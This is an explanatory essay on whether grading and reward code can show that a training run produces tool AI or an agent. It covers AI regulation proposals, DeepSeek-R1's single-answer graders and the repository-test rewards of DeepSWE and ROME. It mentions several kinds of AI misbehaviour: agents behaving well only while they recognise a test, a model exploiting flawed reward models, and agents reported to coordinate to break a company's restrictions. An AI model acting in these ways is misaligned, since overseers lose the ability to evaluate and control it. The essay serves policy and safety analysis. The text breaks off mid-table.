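# Single-answer checks and whole-episode rewards as signs of agent training

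## Tool AI, agents and the reward code that might tell them apart

In reinforcement learning, a program scores an AI model's attempts at a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring program, or grader, can be very short. For a mathematics problem, it may only compare the model's final number with a stored answer. For a software task, it may run a set of tests after the model has spent an hour reading files, editing them and running commands. Many papers call the grader a verifier, and call a score from this kind of check a verifiable reward.

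Suppose an inspector must use a developer's grading code to determine whether a training run will produce tool AI or an agent. Tool AI answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals on its own. Agent training improves a model's ability to pursue a goal through many actions whose results it observes. At first glance, a check on a single number suggests a tool, while a test suite that runs after an hour of independent work suggests an agent. Several proposals for limiting AI would treat the two kinds of system very differently, so it matters whether this impression holds for published systems.

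### Why an inspector would want to know

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues that governments should stop developers from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and encourage them to build tool AI. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above the level of the most capable humans. His proposals mainly concern computing power. He wants standard accounting of the computation used to train and run models, and hard caps on the computation used for each. He also proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine the three properties, safe harbours from that liability for developers of more limited systems, and regulation tiered by risk.

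The caps are fairly straightforward to verify, since only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Liability is harder to determine because a count of operations does not measure how autonomous a system is. The safe harbour also gives every developer a reason to describe its product as the limited kind, so a court applying Aguirre's rule would need other evidence, which it might find in the training code.

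Proof of agent training could settle only part of the question, though, because it would bear on autonomy and leave generality and intelligence open. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead of AGI, permits a wider class of systems than the everyday sense of "tool" covers. The least problematic systems there include passive "oracles" that only answer questions, an auction-bidding bot that is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which is very capable but narrow and easy to control. A definition based on goal pursuit alone would probably exclude the bot, which acts on its own, and AlphaGo, which plays to win. Aguirre includes them because they lack the other properties.

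*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) uses planning as its dividing line and adopts the term "long-term planning agent". Jakub Kraus read out the definition when he interviewed Michael Cohen for the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024: an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon.

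The definition is motivated by a worry about systems whose objective is to maximise their reward. If such a system is capable enough and its operators may at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to take them out of the loop. Cohen and colleagues hold that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents if they would be sufficiently capable, and put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them.

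Grading code is of interest mainly because of this proposal, since Cohen and colleagues do not expect tests of a finished system to expose the danger. Cohen told Kraus that an agent that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and that years of good results from agents that could not recognise one would be irrelevant to those that can. If behaviour is poor evidence, the record of how a developer made the system becomes more useful. The definition also depends on what an algorithm is designed to do, and few parts of a training run are more closely tied to that purpose than the rule that assigns reward.

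Cohen called long-horizon reinforcement learning agents the central example of the category in current research. When Kraus pressed him on where to draw the boundary, he suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and training regime an agent would need to have them. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, since he does not expect them to turn their abilities to radically superhuman activities, however good the imitation. But he counted ordinary chatbots as weak reinforcement learners if their developers had tuned them on human feedback. A rule covering every system trained with reinforcement learning would therefore include many chat products, so an inspector has to check what kind of reinforcement learning was used.

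*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes a rival criterion that makes training less important. It notes that regulators commonly use training compute to judge critical risks, and argues for looking at how far an agent operates on its own. An agent's autonomy depends on deployment as well as training. A company can put a chat model in a harness, a program that runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to outside software and returns the results. The company then has an agent of sorts without having done any agent training, and no grading code would reveal it.

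The most prominent American bill on the subject does not distinguish systems by whether they were trained as agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reported that it would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a slightly lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance or could easily be modified to do so. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also covers "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to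 help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A separate, temporary pause would apply to systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more.

So the ban is defined by capability and the pause by compute, which is slightly surprising because the sponsors' own case focused heavily on agents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September, Senator Sanders's office pointed to more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI that found their own way onto the internet, messaged one another and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. One clear advantage of a capability definition is that a developer cannot escape it by rearranging its training code. The code might still matter as supporting evidence. Roll Call reported that firms would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development,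 and a plan to reward success on long independent tasks surely bears on whether the resulting system will be able to "plan and carry out" anything. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, so an inspector who would review such plans remains hypothetical for now.

### How reinforcement learning works on a language model

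A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to assign a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, which is a form of imitation. They usually then use reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score the model's answers but no example answers to copy.

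In one round of training, the model receives the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and writes some working, then a final number. Because the model draws its tokens at random, a second attempt at the same prompt will usually differ. The grader compares the final number with 408 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For every token in the attempt, the training algorithm calculates which small changes to the weights would make that token more likely in that position. It applies those changes if the attempt did well and reverses them if it did badly. The developer repeats this over a large stock of prompts. The grader doesn't identify which lines of the working were sound, so good habits of working become more common only because they appear more often in attempts that end in the right number.

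In single-answer verification, the check follows a single model output, with no interaction before it. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model, is the best-known model trained this way.

Instead of a sum, the prompt might describe a bug in a software repository. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request to outside software, in this case to list the files. The harness runs the command and adds the listing to the text, and the model writes its next output from the longer text. Each complete model output is a turn, and everything from the prompt to the final score is an episode. After perhaps forty turns, the model reports that it has finished, and the grader runs the repository's tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Several published coding agents are rewarded this way. A single score for the result of many turns is a whole-episode outcome reward.

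The round still has a prompt, an attempt, a grader, a reward and an update, but the attempt is now longer and includes text that the model did not write and could not have predicted with certainty.

### One step or many

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, formalize both kinds of training as decision processes. A decision process has states, actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a horizon T, the number of steps. They contrast the two as follows.

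| | One-step training | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The state of the whole environment, sₜ, which changes as the episode goes on |
| Input to the model | The full state | An observation oₜ, which may leave out much of sₜ |
| Actions | Text | Text, and actions that query tools or alter the environment |
| Next state | Always the end of the episode | Uncertain; depends on sₜ and the action aₜ |
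| Reward | One score, r(a) | A task reward on completion, possible sub-rewards for progress at a step, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon | T = 1 | T > 1 |
| Quantity to maximise | The expected value of r(a) | The expected value of the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps |

The right-hand column is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means the model has to act on incomplete information. For example, a coding agent receives the output of its last command but not the whole disk. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

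Zhang and colleagues call the left-hand column "preference-based reinforcement fine-tuning". The name fits the older practice of rewarding a model according to human preferences, but it fits less well now because they also put rule-based verifiers in that column, citing DeepSeek-R1 as the example. The placement is useful to an inspector because it puts a mathematics answer that a program checks once on the T = 1 side, however hard the mathematics.

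A figure for the horizon is of little use to an inspector without its unit. The survey's T counts turns, so an answer with ten thousand tokens of reasoning still has T = 1, because the model produces it in one go and receives nothing from outside until the end. A developer could equally well treat each token as a step, which would give the same answer a horizon of ten thousand. A third unit is time, which seems closest to what Cohen and colleagues mean by a long time horizon. The number of turns doesn't determine the time taken, since forty turns may take three minutes or three days.

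The contrast in reward is also less sharp than it looks in the table. If an agent receives a whole-episode outcome reward and no sub-rewards, every term in the sum is zero except the last, which is the task reward multiplied by γ to the power T − 1. If γ is 1, as a developer who does not care about speed might choose, the sum reduces to the expected task reward, which has the same form as the one-step objective. Zhang and colleagues keep γ strictly below 1 in their formula, but training on a single final score commonly omits discounting. When it does, the only formal difference is the environment between the prompt and the score.

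Zhang and colleagues wrote their survey to organise a research literature, and they characterise agentic reinforcement learning by the abilities it aims to develop, such as planning, tool use and memory. An episode with two turns satisfies T > 1, but that alone is not enough to call a model a long-term planning agent.

### The GRPO calculation

The same point comes out more concretely in the arithmetic of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, one of the standard algorithms in the field. Zhang and colleagues credit it to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. GRPO compares several attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If n attempts receive the rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

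Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Further terms in the algorithm limit how far a single update can move the model.

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each difference squared is 0.25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. Dividing each difference by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Some software divides by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 and changes only the scale.) If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a rare success carries more weight. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every difference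 would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

This calculation does not use the length of the attempts. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1 whether the four scores belong to one-line answers to 17 × 24 or to forty-turn attempts at the repository bug. Length can still affect the update afterwards, because the original algorithm averages over the tokens of each attempt, so a single token in a long episode moves the model less than one in a short answer. But an inspector with a log of rewards and advantages would find identical numbers for a calculator exercise and an autonomous programmer.

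In the forty-turn case, everything the model wrote in a successful episode gets the advantage of +1. If the model deleted the wrong file in turn 7 and restored it in turn 8, the update reinforces both turns. This is a crude form of credit assignment, the training algorithm's rule for dividing a reward among the tokens or turns that preceded it. It can still work because, as in the mathematics example, useful turns appear more often in successes than in failures over many episodes. For finer credit assignment, a developer can score each turn separately, or train a second model to estimate how promising the situation was at each point and credit each turn with the improvement that followed it.

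### Three signs and two kinds of error

This suggests three signs an inspector could look for in the code. Each is a claim about training runs, and published systems can provide counterexamples.

1. **Episode horizon.** If the grader scores a single turn, the run is training tool AI. If it scores an episode of many turns, the run is agent training.
2. **Credit assignment.** If the training code divides the reward among turns, the run is agent training. If it gives the same credit to every token of an attempt, the run is training tool AI.
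3. **Intermediate checks.** If the grader scores parts of an attempt before its end, the run is agent training. If it scores only the final result, the run is training tool AI.

The claim about horizon has the best theoretical support. It follows the T = 1 contrast directly, and an argument from incentives also supports it. Cohen described to Kraus his design for "boxed myopic AI", in which an agent works in a sealed room with one person and each episode ends before the door opens. Only reward within the current episode affects the agent's choices, so it gains nothing by arranging events outside the room, even if it could predict them perfectly. On this account, the end of the episode limits what training gives the agent a reason to influence. That limit depends on time and access, which the number of turns only roughly approximates.

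Credit assignment seems a weaker sign of agent training. It is worth considering only because Zhang and colleagues list long-horizon credit assignment among the features of agentic reinforcement learning. But the forty-turn GRPO run above spreads one score evenly over every token, so under the claim as it stands, that run would count as tool AI.

Intermediate checks could be a sign of agent training or a sign against it. The survey classes reward functions with sub-rewards for progress as agentic and those with a single score as non-agentic, and the claim follows the survey. One could argue the reverse about as strongly. Checking every step leaves the model little freedom in how it reaches the result, while rewarding only the result leaves the method entirely to the model, and that freedom is a good part of what people fear in agents. The evidence might support either reading, or neither.

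A sign gives a false alarm when it flags tool AI as an agent, and it misses when it passes agent training as tool AI training. The two errors do different kinds of harm, and people weigh those harms differently. Under Aguirre's liability rule, the maker of a useful medical system could lose its safe harbour because of a false alarm, while a miss could leave a general agent under the lightest rules. Cohen told Kraus that false alarms are certain. He thought better research could reduce them, but he was not optimistic about a very tight boundary and did not think regulators could safely wait for one. Someone who gives more weight to the benefits of AI, or to the Sanders-Casar bill's prison terms of up to twenty years, might want much stronger proof before acting on a flag. Misses can also be deliberate, since a developer who knows which sign the inspector relies on has a motive to write code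 that lacks it.

To count either kind of error, an inspector has to establish independently whether a run produced a tool or an agent. The inspector has to judge this by whether the finished system returns a result on request or works towards a goal through a series of actions, adjusting to what comes back. If the inspector classified the system by its grader instead, every sign would be right by definition.

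## DeepSeek-R1: one answer, checked once

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for one step in the training of Tülu 3, an open language model it released in November 2024. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, trained it on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and applied RLVR last.

Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* that September, describes two models. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained only to predict text. R1-Zero then went through only reinforcement learning, with a single check on each response, which makes it the purer example of single-answer verification. R1, which DeepSeek released as its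 main product, went through several more stages and is the more realistic example.

### The two graders

At each training step, the DeepSeek team sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the 16 with one another. The mathematics set had 26,000 questions, from regional contests to international olympiads, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its reference answer. The team left out proofs because they are hard for a program to check.

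The model has to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command that is easy for a program to find. In outline, the mathematics grader does this:

```
def grade_maths(response, reference):
    answer = find_boxed_answer(response)
    if answer is None:
        return 0
    return 1 if equivalent(answer, reference) else 0
```

Most of the difficulty is in `equivalent`, which should accept 0.5 for 1/2 and 3x + x² − 2 for x² + 3x − 2. When DeepSeek tests its finished models, it rounds numbers where necessary and parses expressions with SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess scores 1 and sound reasoning with a slip in the last line scores 0.

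For programming, the team used 17,000 competition problems, each with hidden tests of correctness and speed. The grader for these is slightly longer:

```
def grade_code(response, tests):
    program = extract_code(response)
    if not compiles(program):
        return 0
    for test in tests:
        output = run(program, test.input, time_limit)
        if output != test.expected_output:
            return 0
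    return 1
```

The competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their tests, so for problems from those sites the team had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate test inputs. The team threw out any test that known correct submissions failed, and from the rest it selected tests that exposed known incorrect ones. The programming data also included 8,000 bugs from real software projects, each of which the model being trained had to repair in one response.

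According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, in both mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues also added an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The format reward probably mattered only early on. Once every response in a group has the right format, it raises every score and the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average from each score.

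### Why a sandbox is not a sign of an agent

The code grader has to run programs that no person has read, and a training step can produce hundreds of them. Any of these programs might loop forever, fill the disk or delete files, so a careful developer will run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and network access. DeepSeek's system runs them with a "code executor", which is in the same module as the answer matcher and the format checker. The module's checks take long enough that the team schedules them to run while the model generates new responses.

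So an inspector who finds a large cluster of sandboxes running model-written code cannot tell from that alone which kind of training is under way. Tracing where the sandbox's output goes is more useful. In R1's training, the test results were used to calculate the reward and the model never received them as text, whereas in agent training the output goes back to the model. The two arrangements can use identical sandboxes and may differ by only a few lines of code.

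### Longer responses, still one turn

The graders gave no reward for length, but R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem. The team capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then at 65,536 until training ended at step 10,400. Both length and accuracy jumped when the cap went up. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth solely to the model's "intrinsic adaptation", which seems a little strong given that they had raised the limit on length during training.

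The wording of the responses also changed during training. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. The finished R1 solved 61.8% of a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests. It used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not have this kind of training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

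In a response of this kind, the model reacts only to its own earlier text, although it can look like an agent because it tries one approach, abandons it and tries another. Responses grew much longer during training, but each episode was still a single turn.

The results were striking in January 2025, though later models have surpassed them. On AIME 2024, an American high-school math contest, R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 reached 79.8%, about level with the 79.2% of OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model at the time. On Codeforces, R1 did better than 96.3% of human participants.

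### What DeepSeek added to make R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly outside reasoning tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, it scored 24.7, compared with 70.0 for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek went back to the base model and built R1 in four stages.

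DeepSeek-R1's training began with a few thousand worked examples. The team filtered R1-Zero's responses for correct answers and readable formatting, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and used a language model to produce more in that style. They then ran a round of reinforcement learning with the rule-based graders and a small extra reward for the share of words in the right language.

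The next stage was supervised training on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning responses that the partly trained model had produced and that had passed a check. For some questions, DeepSeek-V3 now did the check by comparing the response with a reference answer. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering.

The final round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based graders with two reward models, which are trained to predict human-style judgements. One was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to score helpfulness, and the other on 106,000 labelled examples to score safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model being trained started to exploit flaws in them. In one run the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

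R1 is therefore only partly a product of answer checking. The last stage resembles the tuning on human feedback that led Cohen to count ordinary chatbots as weak reinforcement learners. The added graders widened what DeepSeek rewarded, but like the original ones they score one response at a time, so the episode is no longer than before. Nearly all the supervised examples were also single exchanges, which Guo and colleagues warn may limit R1 in longer conversations.

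### Repairing software by a fixed workflow

R1 resolved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, against 48.9% for o1 and 50.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result seems out of place for a model of this kind, because developers commonly use the benchmark to measure coding agents. Its tasks are 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, and a system resolves one by producing a code change that passes the project's tests.

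DeepSeek obtained this score with Agentless, a framework that Xia and colleagues published in 2024. Agentless prompts the model with a series of separate questions, in the same order for every bug, and does not let it choose what to do. A program gives the model the project's structure and prompts it to identify the files that look relevant, then the functions, then the lines. The program then prompts it for several candidate repairs, runs tests on them and selects one.

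The scores at each stage of training give some idea of what single-answer reinforcement learning contributed.

| Model | Most recent training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat training | 42.0% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 43.2% |
| R1, first stage | Worked examples | 39.6% |
| R1, second stage | Reinforcement learning with rule-based graders | 44.6% |
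| R1, third stage | 800,000 supervised examples | 45.6% |
| R1, finished | Reinforcement learning with all graders | 49.2% |

In R1's own pipeline, the model gained 5.0 points after the first round of reinforcement learning and 3.6 after the second, although it never explored a software project in either. Training a model to give better single answers does seem to make it a better component for a system that performs long tasks. But the effect was modest, and R1-Zero beat DeepSeek-V3 by only 1.2 points here, compared with 38.7 on AIME. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests take so long to run. The training data did include some bug repairs, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar problems rather than from better general reasoning.

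For an inspector, a good score on a benchmark associated with agents is not proof of agent training, because a fixed program can supply the sequence of steps. A run that trains only single answers can also improve a system that someone else later builds around the model. R1's score doesn't measure how well the model would have done if it had chosen its own commands and read the results.

### Single-answer training since R1

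Developers have continued to use the method. Ai2's announcement *tulu 3 405B* (2025), from the same month as R1, describes applying the institute's open recipe to a model with 405 billion parameters. The recipe still included the verifiable-reward stage, along with supervised training on example answers and tuning on preference pairs. Ai2 found that the verifiable-reward stage improved mathematics scores more at this size than at 70 or 8 billion parameters, and compared this result with DeepSeek's findings.

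Research on the single-answer stage continued in 2026. In *Bellman Policy Optimization*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen base model on mathematics problems alone, with 16 responses per problem, as DeepSeek had done, and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They changed the update rule, which raised average accuracy on the AIME contests of 2024 to 2026 to a peak of 50.5%, 3.1 points above the best of the four rival methods they tested.

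In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) changed the reward instead. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model to a few successful habits, so they used a second language model as a judge to group the responses to each problem by reasoning strategy. They scored a set of responses by multiplying its average correctness by its diversity. A wrong answer can therefore earn positive credit if it belongs to successful sets and uses a strategy the other responses did not. Each attempt is still a single response to a single prompt, although the grading code for such a run might look elaborate enough to be agent training, since it would include a judge model and scores that depend on several attempts at once.

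### What the three signs make of R1

At its release, R1 was tool AI by any ordinary test. It answered when a user asked it something, and it could not use a search engine or even a calculator. All three signs correctly indicate tool AI, but this result is not equally good evidence for each sign's reliability.

The **episode horizon** is one turn. This is the most informative of the three results because it shows that nothing from outside reached the model before the check. Published descriptions use different units. Song and colleagues treat every token as an action, while Orney and colleagues call the same kind of training a single-turn generation problem. An inspector would therefore have to read the code rather than rely on the developer's description.

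On **credit assignment**, GRPO gives every token of a response the same credit, which points to tool AI. DeepSeek could easily have used PPO instead, an older algorithm that usually trains a second model to assign credit more finely. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO once tuned. DeepSeek preferred GRPO largely because PPO's second model takes so much memory and computation. With PPO, R1 would have been the same kind of system, but this sign would have been unclear because the code would have divided credit unevenly within a single turn.

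DeepSeek-R1's training had no **intermediate checks** either. The format and language rewards each concern one aspect of the response, but the code calculates them only after the response is complete. DeepSeek tried using models to score individual reasoning steps, but gave them up because steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and the model being trained can easily exploit the scoring model. These engineering problems would affect many agents too, so the absence of intermediate checks is weak evidence that a developer meant to build a tool.

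All three signs therefore classify R1 correctly, but only the first does so for a good reason. The result was also temporary. Guo and colleagues listed the lack of tool use among R1's limitations and expected the next version to fix it, because they thought a reinforcement learning environment for tool use would not be hard to build.

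## DeepSWE and ROME: coding agents rewarded when repository tests pass

Other developers soon built environments of this kind, and software repair was an obvious choice because most projects come with their own tests. In July 2025, six months after R1, the Berkeley research group Agentica and the cloud company Together AI released DeepSWE, a coding agent that earned reward only for making a repository's tests pass. A group of teams at Alibaba followed with ROME in December. Given a bug report, both systems explore the project, run commands, edit files in response to the results, and decide when to stop. They are agents in the ordinary sense, so a reliable sign of agent training should apply to both.

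### How a repository-test grader works

The design comes from SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers fix a bug, they usually add tests that would have caught it. Task makers copy the repository from just before the fix, use the bug report as the prompt and withhold the new tests. They sort the tests into two lists. Fail2Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. Pass2Pass tests already pass and should still pass afterward, so they catch repairs that break something else.

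The agent's result is a patch, a record of the lines it has added and removed. In outline, the grader does this:

```
def grade_repository(task, patch):
    repo = fresh_copy(task.original_repository)
    if not apply(repo, patch):
        return 0
    install(repo, task.held_back_tests)
    for test in task.fail_to_pass + task.pass_to_pass:
        if not passes(repo, test, time_limit):
            return 0
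    return 1
```

The fresh copy is used so that any packages the agent installed, programs it left running or tests it edited don't affect the score. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation of a training framework, describes a setting that grades each patch in a new container. The agent also must not have access to the held-back tests while it works. In *Let It Flow*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe uploading ROME's tests only at the evaluation stage, so that the agent could not write code to suit them.

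Suppose a small billing library has a function, `split_bill`, that divides a sum in cents among several people. According to the bug report, 100 cents split three ways comes to only 99. The Fail2Pass test requires `split_bill(100, 3)` to return 34, 33 and 33. One of the Pass2Pass tests requires `split_bill(90, 3)` to return 30, 30 and 30. An episode might go like this:

1. The agent lists the project's files.
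2. It opens the file that contains `split_bill`.
3. It runs `split_bill(100, 3)` and gets 33, 33 and 33.
4. It edits the function to add one cent to the first share.
5. It runs the project's existing tests, and the 90-cent test fails because the function now returns 31, 30 and 30.
6. It edits the function again, to hand out only the cents left over.
7. It runs both cases and gets the right shares.
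8. It submits.

The patch passes the tests on both lists, so the reward is 1. If the agent had submitted after turn 4, the patch would have passed the Fail2Pass test but failed a Pass2Pass test, and the reward would have been 0, the same as for an agent that changed nothing.

The model receives the output of the test run in turn 5 as text but gets no reward for it. Training like this therefore executes code both to inform the model and to score it, often in identical containers.

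The grader looks much like DeepSeek's grader for competition problems, and it doesn't record how many turns the patch took. SWE-bench Verified used the same kind of test to grade R1's repairs, even though the fixed Agentless workflow determined every step. An inspector therefore needs both the harness that produces the patch and the function that scores it.

Repository tests are also less dependable than a stored number. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) set aside three of 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks, two because an empty patch passes them and one because its tests run past the time limit. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) ran each training task's tests 50 times and removed any task with inconsistent results. This and other filters, such as a limit on the size of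 the repair, left 7,249 of 21,336 tasks.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that could already reason at length before answering. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the developers' own account, describes applying reinforcement learning directly, without first training the model on examples of coding episodes, and compares this with R1-Zero. The comparison is a little loose because Qwen3-32B, unlike R1-Zero's base model, had already been through its makers' reasoning and chat training.

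DeepSWE was trained on about 4,500 problems from R2E-Gym, a collection of repositories packaged so that an agent can run their code. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a subset of 4,578 tasks from ten repositories, none of which appear in SWE-bench. The agent had four tools: a shell, a search function, a file editor and a command to finish. At each training step, it made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, which required 512 containers at once. The final run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

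The reward was 1 if the patch passed a selected sample of the Fail2Pass and Pass2Pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. This time limit was shorter than the official benchmark's 30 minutes, but the tests may have covered less because they were only a sample.

The developers used a modified GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation and compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, a successful one has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a failed one has 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. The update applies the advantage only to the tokens the model wrote, not to the tool output.

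#### Episodes that run out of time or space

An attempt on a mathematics problem can run out of tokens, and a coding episode can also run out of turns or time. DeepSWE's time limit was 20 minutes of generation. The developers left all episodes that reached any of these limits out of the update, whether or not their code would have passed the tests, and called this compact filtering.

The developers use compact filtering because an agent may write a correct patch in its first ten turns without recognising it, then keep changing unrelated files until it hits a limit. If the patch still passes, a whole-episode outcome reward reinforces the aimless edits along with the good ones, and the developers found that such rewards could eventually make training collapse. With compact filtering, the agent earns reward only when it submits deliberately, which encourages it to test its work before stopping.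 Single-answer verification gives an agent little practice in judging when a task is done.

Golubev and colleagues, who trained a coding agent at the cloud company Nebius, penalised long episodes instead. Past a threshold number of turns, the deduction from the reward grows linearly and reaches 1 at the maximum length, so a successful patch submitted on the last permitted turn receives no reward.

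#### Permitted length and results

The developers evaluated DeepSWE with a limit of 100 steps and a context of 64K tokens, which had to hold both the tool output and the model's own writing. The training limits are less clear because two versions of a page in the documentation for rLLM, the group's training software, give different figures. *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* labels the training script "16K context", while *DeepSWE* lists 65,536 tokens. An inspector would need the configuration of the actual run to resolve the discrepancy.

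In 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, with the final score averaged over 16 runs. The agent solved 71.0% of the tasks in at least one of 16 attempts. It scored 59% when a procedure was used to choose the best of the 16, a record for an open-weight system at the time. On a single attempt, however, the smaller Devstral-Small scored higher, at 46.6%, with a different harness.

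In one failed experiment, the developers first trained the agent on episodes from Anthropic's Claude models, but it was no better after 100 further rounds of reinforcement learning. In another, they trained it on two other task collections, but it improved little and often failed all eight attempts at a task. GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts in a group get the same score, so a whole-episode outcome reward works only if the starting model can already solve some of the tasks.

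Researchers still use this approach, but DeepSWE's score is dated. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,518 R2E-Gym tasks, using GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0 from the final tests. The model's first-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 27.9% to 38.9%. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3.5 family scored 41.2% without this training, close to DeepSWE's result with less than a third of the parameters.

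Liufu and colleagues then added a second attempt after each failure. Before the second attempt, the harness resets the repository and gives the agent the failed patch and the test output. Each attempt is scored separately, so a later success does not change the score of a failed first attempt to 1. Training this way raised the first-attempt score to 41.7%. The agent solved 52.8% of tasks within two attempts, compared with 48.5% for the agent trained by GRPO alone.

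### ROME

ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. Wang and colleagues first trained it to predict about 500 billion tokens of mostly structured coding material, then about 300 billion tokens of recorded agent behaviour, much of it from stronger models. Next came supervised training on about a million examples, 70% of them agent tasks. Reinforcement learning was the last stage, using roughly 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty chosen from about 60,000 candidates. The grading code therefore covers only this last stage, and the model had learned to act as an agent well before any test suite scored it.

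As in the `split_bill` example, an episode receives the reward only if every unit test passes. Wang and colleagues changed the credit assignment. They divide an episode into "interaction chunks", each running from one exchange with the environment to the next and usually ending in a tool call, so a chunk is roughly one turn. They treat each chunk as one action in a decision process, because most individual tokens have no effect outside the model and an entire episode contains too many decisions to treat as a single action.

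The credit for chunk k is

Gₖ = γ^Δ × R

where R is the final reward, Δ is the number of chunks from chunk k to the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Every token in the chunk gets the same credit. If γ is 0.9, an illustrative figure, the eight turns of the billing episode receive:

| Turn | Action | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | 0.48 |
| 2 | Open the file | 0.53 |
| 3 | Reproduce the bug | 0.59 |
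| 4 | Make the wrong edit | 0.66 |
| 5 | Run the existing tests | 0.73 |
| 6 | Make the right edit | 0.81 |
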